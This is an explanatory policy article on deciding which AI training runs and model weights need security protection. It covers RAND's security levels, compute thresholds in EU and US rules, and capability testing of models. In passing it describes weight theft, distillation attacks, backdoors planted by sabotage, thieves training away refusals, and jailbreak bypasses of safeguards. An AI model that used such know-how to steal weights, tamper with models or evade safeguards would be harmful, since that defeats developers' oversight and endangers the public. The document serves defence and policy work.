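# Certifying which AI training runs and model weights require security protection

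## What is protected, from whom, and what a designation decides

Once trained, an AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large file of numbers called the model weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* defines them as billions of parameters that training adjusts and that represent the model's knowledge. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Some models could do serious harm in the wrong hands, for example by helping with computer attacks or biological weapons. The strongest protection against theft is slow and expensive to build, so somebody has to decide which models get it. A designation is a formal decision that a given model, or the training run that will produce it, needs protection at a given level.

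A training run is the computation that produces the weights. The developer's computers start with meaningless numbers and adjust them over weeks or months until the model predicts its training data well. In later stages, called fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the developer shapes how the model behaves and which requests it refuses. Engineers measure the total computation in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten (10^25 FLOP is ten trillion trillion operations). A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second.

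During the run, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained weights, so that a failure does not mean starting over. Checkpoints are also worth stealing, because one from late in the run has most of the finished model's abilities, and one from before the last stages may have them without the training to refuse harmful requests.

### What a thief gets

Training a model costs far more than running one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research organisation RAND and the source of the security levels below, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word, and three words make about four tokens). At that price, a thief with $1 million, a little over one percent of GPT-4's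 training cost, could generate some 200 billion tokens of text with the stolen model. These figures are two years old. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing the most capable models, reported that investment in training them was doubling every nine months, so a thief today probably saves more.

According to RAND, the thief still needs chips to run the model on and the model's architecture, the structure in which the weights are arranged. RAND thought the architecture was harder to keep secret than the weights, and that a thief might work it out from the weights.

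Someone who obtains a model's weights also gains control over its safeguards. When a company runs a model on its own computers, it can refuse requests, keep records and close accounts. CBS News reports that Anthropic closed accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Someone who holds the weights can use the model without these controls. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), a leader of an industry task force on the highest level of protection, considers losing control over safeguards much more damaging than losing intellectual property, because the holder can remove the developer's safety training.

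An attacker can take a model by copying its weights file or by distillation, which involves sending the model many questions and training a new model on the answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the three US security agencies warned in September 2026 that six firms based in China had distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on an industrial scale. RAND includes distillation in its list of attack methods. But distillation does not require access to the weights, so better weight security would not have stopped those campaigns.

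Securing a model's weights does not protect the ideas that went into the model. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's sequel to the 2024 study, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer can keep weights on a few secured servers, but techniques are in code, documents and people's heads, and can leak in one conversation. They think an organisation might reasonably protect its weights at the fourth level and its techniques only at the second.

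An intruder may also want to tamper with a model rather than steal it. RAND's 2024 study set tampering aside, but a year later its lead author, Nevo, called for protection against theft, malicious modification and sabotage together in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, giving the example of a foreign power that plants a hidden backdoor in peacetime for use in war. Thiergart goes further and thinks sabotage is the reason security would still matter if Chinese developers caught up. A rival with an equally good model has less reason to steal another, but could still gain a good deal by damaging it. An authority that designates a model therefore has to specify which of these threats it means, because controls that stop files from leaving a facility may still let a corrupted file in.

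### Five classes of attacker, five levels of security

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at weights, in nine groups. Attackers can run unauthorized code, use other people's credentials, break or bypass the access control system, exploit weaknesses specific to machine learning, eavesdrop on equipment and networks, enter buildings, compromise suppliers, and plant, bribe or coerce staff.

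RAND listed an attack vector if it found evidence of real-world use, if most of the experts who commented on the vector thought it new but likely, or if several of them testified to uses that are not public. Readers therefore have to take the experts' word for a few of the most advanced attacks. RAND's main lesson from the list is that the vectors are independent, so even flawless software does not stop an attacker who bribes an administrator.

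The study then ranks attackers in five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the operation they can mount, and matches each class to a security level, SL1 to SL5.

| Attacker and matching level | Typical case | Staff and time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, SL1 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2, SL2 | Professional hackers taking opportunities | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
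| OC3, SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies; also insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; an insider has far fewer resources but has access | Up to $1 million |
| OC4, SL4 | Standard operations of leading state services | 100 people, a year, with state infrastructure | Up to $10 million |
| OC5, SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion |

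The attacker's budget grows tenfold from the first class to the second and from the third to the fourth, but a hundredfold from the second to the third and from the fourth to the fifth. The dollar figures also make the defender look slightly safer than it is, because a state service reuses tools and access it has already paid for, so one more operation costs it much less than the first.

A system at SL1 or SL3 can "likely thwart" the attackers matched to its level, and one at SL2 or SL4 can likely thwart most of their operations. SL5 requires only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of its attackers' operations.

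To decide which defences each level requires, RAND asked its experts to score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack vector was for each class of attacker against an ordinary technology company. It then placed the defence against each vector in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1. Eight vectors scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for the states, and defences against those eight are some of what a company must add to move from SL3 to SL4.

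The scores concern a single operation, but attackers try again. If each attempt had a 5 percent chance of success, at least one of twenty attempts would succeed about 64 percent of the time. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year across all their targets.

Developers would have to take different kinds of measures as the security level rises. SL2 mostly requires following good industry practice without gaps, and its threat model excludes insiders. At SL3, the developer reduces the number of people who can access the weights and requires those who still have access to work through software that hinders copying. At SL4, the developer no longer trusts software alone at the critical points, and hardware limits how fast data can leave.

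Limiting connection speed gives defenders more time to notice a theft. Copying a two-terabyte model takes about four and a half hours over an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection, but some 185 days over one limited to one megabit per second. The experts disagreed sharply about this limit. Some thought it incredibly useful, while others thought it both ineffective and ruinous to legitimate work.

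SL5 requires eight independent layers of security, compared with four for SL4, and a completely isolated network, except for models in production use. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could achieve SL5 yet.

The lower levels of the scale deserve more trust than the upper ones. Experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but their opinions on the top two levels ranged from the view that the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker to the view that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND says the levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and that they do not settle how much security any model should have. They describe which measures protect against which attackers, so someone still has to decide which level each model needs.

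### Designation, audit and release review

A designation assigns a model to a protection level, and people often confuse it with two other decisions. A security audit is an outside check that the protection a designation requires is in place. A release review determines whether the developer may offer the model to users, and on what terms.

*Certified Safe* gives three steps to one regulator but separates them in time, in a scheme that borrows from how the US aviation authority certifies types of aircraft. A planned training run enters the process if it exceeds a certain amount of computation. The regulator verifies the agreed security measures before training starts, and decides on the conditions of deployment only after training.

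A hypothetical model is very good at finding unknown flaws in widely used software. The authority designates it for SL4 because anyone with a copy could use that skill without a filter. Auditors find the main store of weights properly secured, but the model fails its audit because a research team keeps a second copy on an ordinary cluster for experiments. RAND lists extra, less secure copies as a separate attack vector.

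Meanwhile, the release reviewers test the service that the public would use. Filters block requests for attacks and staff watch for suspicious accounts, so the model passes the release review in the same week that it fails the security audit. Both findings are correct. The developer then deletes the stray copy and passes the audit. A month later, a tester discovers that a rephrased request gets past the filters, and the release review turns negative. The designation stays at SL4 throughout, because what a thief could do with the file has not changed.

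This confusion can mislead both developers and regulators. A developer that withholds a model from the public may believe it has dealt with the risk, even though the weights are still on its servers, where they may be at their most valuable. A regulator that treats a good security audit as permission to release a model overlooks that the audit doesn't assess what paying customers will do with it.

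### Why anyone has to choose

SL5 is too expensive to require for everything, so a government has to select what to protect at that level. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would take tens of billions of dollars and the work of several government agencies, and wrote in 2025 that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the draft standard for that level, aims at 2028 or 2029.

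Strict security reduces productivity as well as costing money. According to RAND, SL4 already demands much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the levels below it, and a developer that put every small research model under such rules would do little research. Protecting too many models also weakens security, because a team that guards two hundred models as if all were critical has less attention for the two that are.

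Developers now mostly decide for themselves which training runs and weights to protect. The US government has set one classified threshold, based on cyber capability, in Executive Order 14409. The draft SL5 standard leaves each organisation to decide which of its models are covered.

Nevo gives two reasons to expect companies to choose too little security. Most of the harm from a theft falls on other people, and a company that spends heavily on security while its competitors do not falls behind them. In 2025 he found that companies' public commitments fit this expectation. Google DeepMind planned only SL2, which does not protect against crime syndicates or insiders, for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measures for models that would make biological or chemical terror more likely. Both companies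 may have revised their policies since. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed, from personal impression, that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, but no developer publishes its level.

Events at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 fit the argument about competition. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, US agents arrested one of the company's engineers, whom prosecutors charged with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer has not been convicted, and the charge concerns conversations rather than weights. The more relevant evidence comes from five people familiar with the company, who said that staff had warned of lax controls since before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, and that some concluded management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.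 OpenAI says it invests heavily in security, and one source said that in August it had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure. Accounts from unnamed sources are weak evidence of how secure a company is, but somewhat better evidence that speed and security compete for the same people.

### Models that anyone may download

RAND observes that once a developer publishes a model's weights, there is no longer any value in securing particular copies. Anyone can download the weights, so designating a published model would require its developer to guard one copy among thousands.

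Before publication the case is different, because the developer can still change its mind. A company might train a model for open release, test it in the last month, and find it far better at dangerous biology than anyone expected. It could keep the model closed or try to remove the ability before release, but neither would help much if somebody had copied a late checkpoint a few weeks earlier. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing Meta's language model in 2023 and a model by the French company Mistral in 2024. Tampering is also a worry before publication, since a backdoor that an intruder plants then would go out to everyone who downloads the model.

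All this assumes that developers test their models before publishing them, and many hardly do. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all the evaluation approaches that the paper proposes, and most met none. A company that does not test for a dangerous ability will not find out in time that the weights needed protection. That is an argument for designating some runs provisionally before anyone knows what the model can do.

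Stealing a closed model adds little harm if the thief could download an equally capable one for free, however much the closed model cost to train. CBS News reports that the Chinese company Moonshot says its open-weight Kimi K3 still trails the best closed models overall but beats some of them at certain tasks. As open models improve, a designation that made sense one year may no longer be needed two years later.

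### The decision in order

An official or a standards body that wants to designate models faces these steps, roughly in this order:

1. Select training runs by computing power, which a developer can estimate before the run begins.
2. Select models by measured capability, because two models with the same FLOP can differ a great deal in what they can do.
3. Decide when to judge. A designation before training has to be provisional, and one after training may come too late to protect the checkpoints. The authority also needs a rule for withdrawing a designation.
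4. Set the level of security, from SL1 to SL5, according to who would want the model and what they could do with it.
5. Settle who makes these judgements, and how much of the test the public and the developers may see.
6. Send auditors to check that the required protection exists and works.
7. Phase the duties in, with enough notice for developers to build what takes years to build.

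## Selecting training runs by computing power

An authority that wants a model protected from its first checkpoint has to act before anyone can test what the model can do, and the developer keeps its data and methods secret. The authority can still select runs by computing power, because that has to be settled in advance. The developer reserves thousands of chips for months and, as the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains, sets a "compute budget", a fixed number of operations for the run.

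A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. It is useful only to the extent that computation predicts capability. The evidence for this is that, with a given model design, more computation tends to produce a better model. The bureau that runs US export controls judged computation a "reasonable proxy" for performance and committed to considering better measures as they appear.

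Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues point to further practical advantages of compute thresholds in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. An outsider can verify how much computation a run used after training, and runs near the usual thresholds cost so many millions of dollars that universities and small companies never come close. They concede that computation does not track every risk and is an imprecise guide to how harmful a model may be.

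### Estimating a run in advance

The usual estimate needs two numbers, the size of the model and the amount of text it will train on. For each token of training text, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. That is 2 FLOP. Working out how to correct the parameter takes about 4 more. So:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

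Many large models use only some of their parameters to process each token, so the formula counts only these active parameters. Training a model with 400 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13), or 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the model has two trillion parameters in total, an official who mistakenly used the total would get 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP, five times the correct figure.

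The official can check the answer against the hardware. Suppose the developer has reserved 50,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and expects to get 40 percent of that speed in practice. The cluster then performs 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second and needs about 42 days for the run. A developer that declared this model but booked the cluster for four months would need to explain the extra time.

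### What counts towards the total

After pre-training, the first stage, the run has used 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the 10^25 threshold in EU law but below the 10^26 threshold that US rules have used. The developer then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and software adjusts its weights according to how well the attempts went. If this stage adds half as much computation again, the total rises to 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP. The model then exceeds the US threshold only if the rule counts reinforcement learning as well as pre-training.

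There is no agreed standard for which computation to count as part of a training run. According to Pistillo and colleagues, published estimates typically cover only the final pre-training run and leave out test runs and later stages. Leaving out the later stages mattered little while they were small, and Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that fine-tuning usually uses less than one percent as much computing power as the original training. But when reinforcement learning uses half as much as pre-training, leaving it out substantially understates the total.

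Even a rule that includes reinforcement learning can leave a gap. Suppose that of the extra 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, 2.7 × 10^25 goes into generating attempts and only 0.9 × 10^25 into changing the weights. Someone who counts only the computation for changing the weights gets a total of 8.1 × 10^25 and no duty under a 10^26 rule, even though the full total is 1.08 × 10^26.

The bureau's 2025 rule, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, has the most detailed accounting of these texts. It excludes the work of collecting and curating training data. But if more than ten percent of the training operations involve unpublished data generated by a single model, the operations that generated the data also count. That single model can be an earlier checkpoint of the model being trained. In the example, the weight changes make up 11 percent of the 8.1 × 10^25 operations, so the attempts probably count and put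 the run over the threshold. This is uncertain because the note's drafters seem to have had synthetic training text in mind rather than reinforcement learning. With slightly fewer weight changes, the share would drop below ten percent, the attempts would not count, and the run would be well under the threshold. A developer near a threshold can therefore end up on either side of it without changing the model much.

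### The thresholds in law

Six European and American texts have used or proposed a compute line. In October 2026, developers have to comply with two of them.

| Rule | Line in FLOP | What counts | When the developer reports | Weight security | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 | All training, including fine-tuning and synthetic data | Within two weeks of crossing the line or learning that the run will cross it | "Adequate" cybersecurity | In force |
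| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Over 10^26; over 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Computing power used in training, with no further detail | On an ongoing basis, including planned runs | Developers report their measures; no minimum | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US Commerce reporting proposal (2024) | Over 10^26 | The training run | Every quarter, looking six months ahead | Developers answer questions about their measures; no minimum | Never made final |
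| US AI Diffusion Rule (2025) | 10^26 or more, closed weights only | All training, and some synthetic data | Licence application before an export | Conditions on some recipients abroad | On the books in March 2026, but unenforced |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Over 10^26 | The original run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | Public report at release; no notice on crossing the line | Large developers publish how they secure unreleased weights | In force |
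| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 | Largely as in California | Large developers register; no notice for each run | Largely as in California | From January 2027 |

In the EU, the computing-power threshold mainly determines who has the burden of proof. Under the AI Act's text of July 2026, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so to pose systemic risk. The developer may argue that its model is an exception because of its specific characteristics, but if the argument fails, the classification stands. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists.

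The notification duty is well suited to protecting weights because the two-week notice period can start before a model reaches the threshold. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the two weeks start when the model meets the requirement "or it becomes known that it will be met". The run in the example would pass 10^25 FLOP on its sixth day. If the two weeks started only then, the notice could arrive on day 20, with the run nearly half finished and several valuable checkpoints already on disk. The legislators reasoned in recital 112, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, that developers allocate computing resources up front and so can know before training ends that they will cross the threshold.

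The Act then sets a loose security requirement. The developer must provide an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, and the voluntary EU Code of Practice gives some detail on what that means. The threshold itself does not distinguish protection against amateurs from protection against a foreign intelligence service.

US federal policy began with disclosure requirements. Executive Order 14110 required developers of models above the computing threshold to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model weights, and what physical and digital security measures protected them. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed collecting this information through a regular survey. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, and the department never finalized the proposal.

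The AI Diffusion Rule went further by restricting where weights could go. A developer needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with 10^26 FLOP or more. The Bureau of Industry and Security would normally approve exports to 18 listed allies and partners and refuse them elsewhere. An exception let companies from the listed places hold weights in most other countries without a licence if the recipient had specified security measures in place. But the rule imposed no security duty on developers that kept their weights in American data centres. This seriously limits its use as a model for designation, since thieves can steal weights from those data centres too.

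The bureau chose a threshold of 10^26 operations because weights of models below that level were already stored around the world, and comparable models were available from foreign sources. For the same reason, it wrote the rule so that the limit could rise with the best open-weight model. A note exempts any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most efficient published methods would need to match the best open-weight model. For example, if that model took 4 × 10^26 operations to train but the best published methods could match it with 2 × 10^26, closed models trained with fewer than 2 × 10^26 would be exempt. The exemption limit does not fall if somebody later publishes a more efficient method, because the bureau wanted exporters to have certainty. It rises when a more capable open-weight model needs more computation. The exemption has no effect until its limit exceeds 10^26,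 and in January 2025 the bureau knew of no open-weight model trained with that many operations.

The bureau's introduction describes the exemption as covering closed models "less powerful" than the best open one, but under the binding note, the test is the number of operations used in training. The two tests can give different answers. A developer with excellent secret methods might beat the open model with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and be exempt. A less skilled developer might use 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train a weaker model and need a licence. The first case is quite plausible because, as the bureau observes, proprietary advances let closed developers get more capability from the same computation.

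The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, with compliance due on 15 May, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. In May the head of the bureau told enforcement officials not to enforce it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. After a later GAO ruling, the law firm Pillsbury advised exporters that the rule was still legally in effect and that they had to weigh the risk of liability, because the statute of limitations is five years. In February 2026 the bureau sent a draft rule rescinding parts of the original to the White House for review, then withdrew the draft in March, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported.

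California's SB 53 requires a developer with a model above the compute threshold and more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from theft and tampering. The law also covers a developer that has started a training run and intends to cross the threshold. It sets no minimum security standard, so a developer with weak security can comply by describing it accurately, although that description is public. New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California on most points. None of the rules in force sets a required security level based on compute.

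### What happens to a fixed line

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation. If the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year, a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. If it falls by a factor of six, the result will take about 2.8 × 10^24. Both amounts are far below the American thresholds. The computation needed would fall below the EU's threshold after about 25 months at the slower rate and 15 months at the faster one.

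The slower rate has reasonable support. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. This equals a reduction by a factor of 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3, so a sixfold annual reduction is slightly outside the range. However, the paper measured how well models predict text, and the computation needed for skill at hacking or biology may fall at a different rate.

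Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. At 4.5 times a year, a developer whose largest run is 10^26 FLOP today would reach 2 × 10^27 in two years. As runs grow, a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are well behind the best. It also misses efficient models that can do what originally worried legislators.

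A computing-power threshold should fall as methods improve if its purpose is to catch a given level of dangerous ability, but it should rise if its purpose is to catch only the most advanced models. Recital 111 of the AI Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, calls for adjustments to reflect "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" but doesn't specify whether the threshold should rise or fall. Under the Diffusion Rule, the threshold could only rise.

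Weight security gives some reason to raise the computing threshold, because a thief gains less by stealing a model that anyone can train cheaply. But this depends on the efficient training methods being public. If one company can reproduce last year's best model with a ninth of the computation and nobody else knows how, the weights are about as valuable to a thief as before, but the training run falls below the threshold.

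### Ability that training FLOP leaves out

Distillation widens this gap. Suppose a developer trains a closed model with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, then trains a smaller model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, mostly on text generated by the closed model. The smaller model may gain much of the larger one's ability. If the larger model has 400 billion active parameters and generates five trillion tokens, at 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, generating the text takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A rule that adds only this amount to the smaller model's training compute gives a total of 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, still well below 10^26.

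The Diffusion Rule accounts for this by adding the computation used to train the larger model to the smaller model's total when the larger model's output makes up more than ten percent of the smaller one's training, unless the larger model's weights are public. This brings the smaller model's total to 1.84 × 10^26 operations, which is over the threshold. The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in 2025, instead covers any model distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million. Both approaches depend on the developer disclosing where its training data came from, which is harder to check than a chip reservation.

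Regulators must decide whether to count the original training when a developer fine-tunes an existing model. If a laboratory uses one percent more computation to teach a model to find software flaws, the result may be much more dangerous. Counting only the new computation would miss this model, but counting all of it would cover any start-up that makes a small change to a large open model. Under the Diffusion Rule, a model built on published weights stayed exempt unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP or 25 percent of the total, whichever was higher. (The rule's introduction gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25.) Under SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, a fine-tuned version of a covered model would have become a new covered model once the fine-tuning reached 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. These thresholds protect small users well, but they are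 close to useless for identifying dangerous specialisation, because it takes far less computation.

A model's capabilities can also depend on how much computation it uses after training. A user can let it reason for longer, or have it try a problem a thousand times and keep the best answer. A model with 400 billion active parameters uses about 8 × 10^11 FLOP per token of output, so an ordinary answer of 2,000 tokens takes 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP. A thousand attempts of 100,000 tokens each take 8 × 10^19 FLOP, or 50,000 times as much, and may solve problems that the single answer did not. This is about a millionth of the computation used in the original training, and none of the rules would add it to the total. How dangerous a set of stolen weights is therefore depends partly on how many chips the thief has, and a developer cannot estimate that from its own training plan.

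### How far a first filter can go

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of this. Pistillo and colleagues want a threshold to be a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with a mechanism for updating it. On this view, catching harmless models matters little because a capability test can exempt them later.

Examining models that cross the threshold is a good way to exempt harmless ones, but it does not catch dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody examines those. A large weather-forecasting model can cross the threshold, show no dangerous ability and be exempted at modest cost. An efficient protein-design model can stay below it and never be examined. For this reason, the 2023 executive order set a separate threshold for biological models that was a thousand times lower, but no US rule has one now. The Commission's power to classify models below the threshold is a better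 safeguard, but the Commission can use it only on models it knows about.

Updating the computing threshold helps if it happens often enough. Suppose an authority wants to catch any model as capable as one that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. If training efficiency triples each year, an authority that revises its threshold annually has to set it at about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or the threshold will be too high before the next revision. If it revises the threshold every two years, it has to start at about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, the two figures are about 1.7 × 10^25 and 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

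Governments have a poor record so far of updating computing thresholds. The AI Act requires the European Commission to amend its threshold when necessary, but the July 2026 text on the Commission's site still has the figure of 10^25 floating-point operations that legislators adopted in June 2024. In California, a state department will recommend changes each year from 2027, but the legislature must act for them to take effect.

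How low the compute threshold can be set depends on what crossing it triggers. If it triggers a short notice and later a test, a low threshold means a few days of paperwork for each developer, and an authority can accept catching many harmless runs. If it triggers SL4, the same threshold would force expensive isolation on dozens of ordinary projects, and developers would have a strong reason to stop at 9.9 × 10^25 or to move computation into whatever stage the rule leaves out. The case for using compute as a filter is therefore strong when it selects runs for testing, but weak when it triggers SL4 directly.

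An authority could also make its compute threshold easier to revise by collecting more detailed figures. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a national register in which developers would report the computation used for training, retraining and post-training, along with a description of their security. With separate figures for each stage, officials could apply a new definition to old runs without asking every developer to recalculate. But developers would register only before public deployment, when the weights may already have been on a server for months. To protect the weights, registration would have to begin when the developer budgets the compute. The paper also proposes setting the threshold above the models of its day, but such a threshold soon misses models that reach the same worrying abilities with less compute.

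## Selecting models by what they can do

A training run below the compute threshold can produce a dangerous model, and one above it can produce a harmless model, so someone eventually has to test the models themselves. A capability threshold is a level of measured ability, for example at breaking into computer networks, above which a rule applies. An official deciding on a release needs to know what customers could do with the service, while one deciding on protection needs to know what a thief could do with the weights, after removing the safeguards, that he couldn't do with models he can already download.

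### What the thief has and the customer lacks

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, an account of preparing GPT-6 Astra for release, reports that the model refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests that try to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also makes Astra refuse more for accounts it considers high-risk and has extended its monitoring of those users. A release reviewer should give weight to these safeguards, but an official deciding whether a model needs protection should give them almost none, because a thief would not be subject to OpenAI's account limits or monitoring and could train the refusals away.

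A thief can also use further training to add abilities that a stolen model lacks. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on protein models whose developers filter dangerous biology out of the training data before publishing the weights. It found that the filtering was effective but would not necessarily last once someone fine-tuned the model. A test of whether a model needs protection from theft therefore has to include some fine-tuning. The amount can reasonably be limited to what a thief would plausibly pay for, since anyone willing to repeat most of the training would have little reason to steal the model.

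Comparing a closed model with downloadable ones matters just as much. Suppose testers give a closed model and the best open-weight model the same tools, the same fine-tuning and 30 attempts each at breaking into a simulated network. If the closed model succeeds 18 times and the open one once, stealing the closed model's weights would give a thief much more capability than they could download. If the open model succeeds 16 times, the theft would add little. This comparison applies only to theft, not to sabotage.

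Downloadable models are a better baseline for judging what stolen weights add than models a thief could use through a paid account, because a developer can close an account or fix a bypass but cannot recall a stolen file. Account access still seems to reduce what the weights add, since a thief may be able to trick the model into giving dangerous help. In December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that every system the institute had tested was still open to some form of bypass, although finding a general one now took hours rather than minutes.

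### How American bills define the models

Two bills in the US Congress define the AI that needs protection by the threat it would pose if stolen. Members of the House introduced the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), H.R. 3919, in June 2025, and two senators introduced the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025*, S. 3202, that November. Both would have the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects government systems, write guidance on securing "covered" AI. Their nearly identical definitions cover advanced AI whose most critical abilities, in the director's judgement, "would pose a grave national security threat if acquired or stolen". Their examples are systems that match or exceed human experts in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear matters, cyber offence, model autonomy, persuasion,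 research and development, and self-improvement.

The words "if acquired or stolen" point the director towards the unguarded model, which is right for this purpose. The examples would be better if they compared models with those that are free to download, rather than with human experts. As written, they cover a highly persuasive model even if a thief could download an equally persuasive one, and leave out a model somewhat below expert level even though a thief could run thousands of copies at once. It is also hard to say who the human experts in model autonomy or self-improvement would be.

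Since these are only examples, the director could correct for all of this. But because the director has that discretion, a developer could not tell from either bill whether its model is covered. Neither bill specifies what evidence the director needs or how a developer could contest the finding.

The bills differ more in what they would have the NSA do. H.R. 3919 focuses on theft. It would also have the agency identify any level of security that would need substantial government involvement, and describe a hypothetical project to build the AI systems it covers in a highly secure government environment. S. 3202 covers sabotage and the supply chain as well as theft. Neither bill would require developers to protect anything.

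Congress did enact a shorter provision on 18 December 2025, as part of the annual defence act. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) orders the NSA director to develop guidance for defending AI technologies against theft by "nation-state adversaries", and to identify vulnerabilities in "advanced" AI. It doesn't define "advanced" or list critical capabilities. These omissions do little harm in guidance, because a developer unsure whether it applies can follow it anyway. If Congress later required developers to follow the guidance, someone would first have to define "advanced".

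### From a worry to a verdict

Testers first have to turn a general worry, such as that a thief could use a model to take over company networks without employing skilled hackers, into a task. The simplest tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden data. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete its expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 percent of attempts. But each challenge tests one skill in isolation, while a real intrusion requires a sequence of dozens of actions across many machines.

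AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated network on which a model can carry out a whole attack. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the entire network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

Next, the testers have to obtain the model as a thief would use it, without filters and ideally without the training to refuse. OpenAI's models had their safeguards disabled in AISI's most recent tests. If the developer supplies only the public version, the model may fail a task because it refused, in which case the testers learn nothing about what a thief could do with it.

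They then have to get the best performance out of the model. A model works through a range by writing commands, reading the results and reasoning about them. All of this uses tokens, so a small token budget can end an attempt that was going well. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models budgets mostly ten to a thousand times the usual size. On a set of very hard mathematics problems, increasing the budget from one million to ten million tokens raised scores by an average of 12 percentage points. On a medical benchmark, the larger budget made almost no difference. On AISI's capture-the-flag challenges, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens.

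Newer models also gained more from large budgets than older ones did, so a tester who keeps the same budget from year to year will underestimate each generation's capabilities by more than the previous generation's.

McFadyen and colleagues also compared models that were told whether each answer was correct with models that were not. On a test of expert knowledge, letting models submit further answers raised scores by 25 points with this feedback and 9 points without it. A thief breaking into a network gets the feedback automatically, because a password either works or fails, while a thief trying to grow a pathogen may wait days for it. Testers should therefore allow feedback in hacking tests but be careful about allowing it in biology tests.

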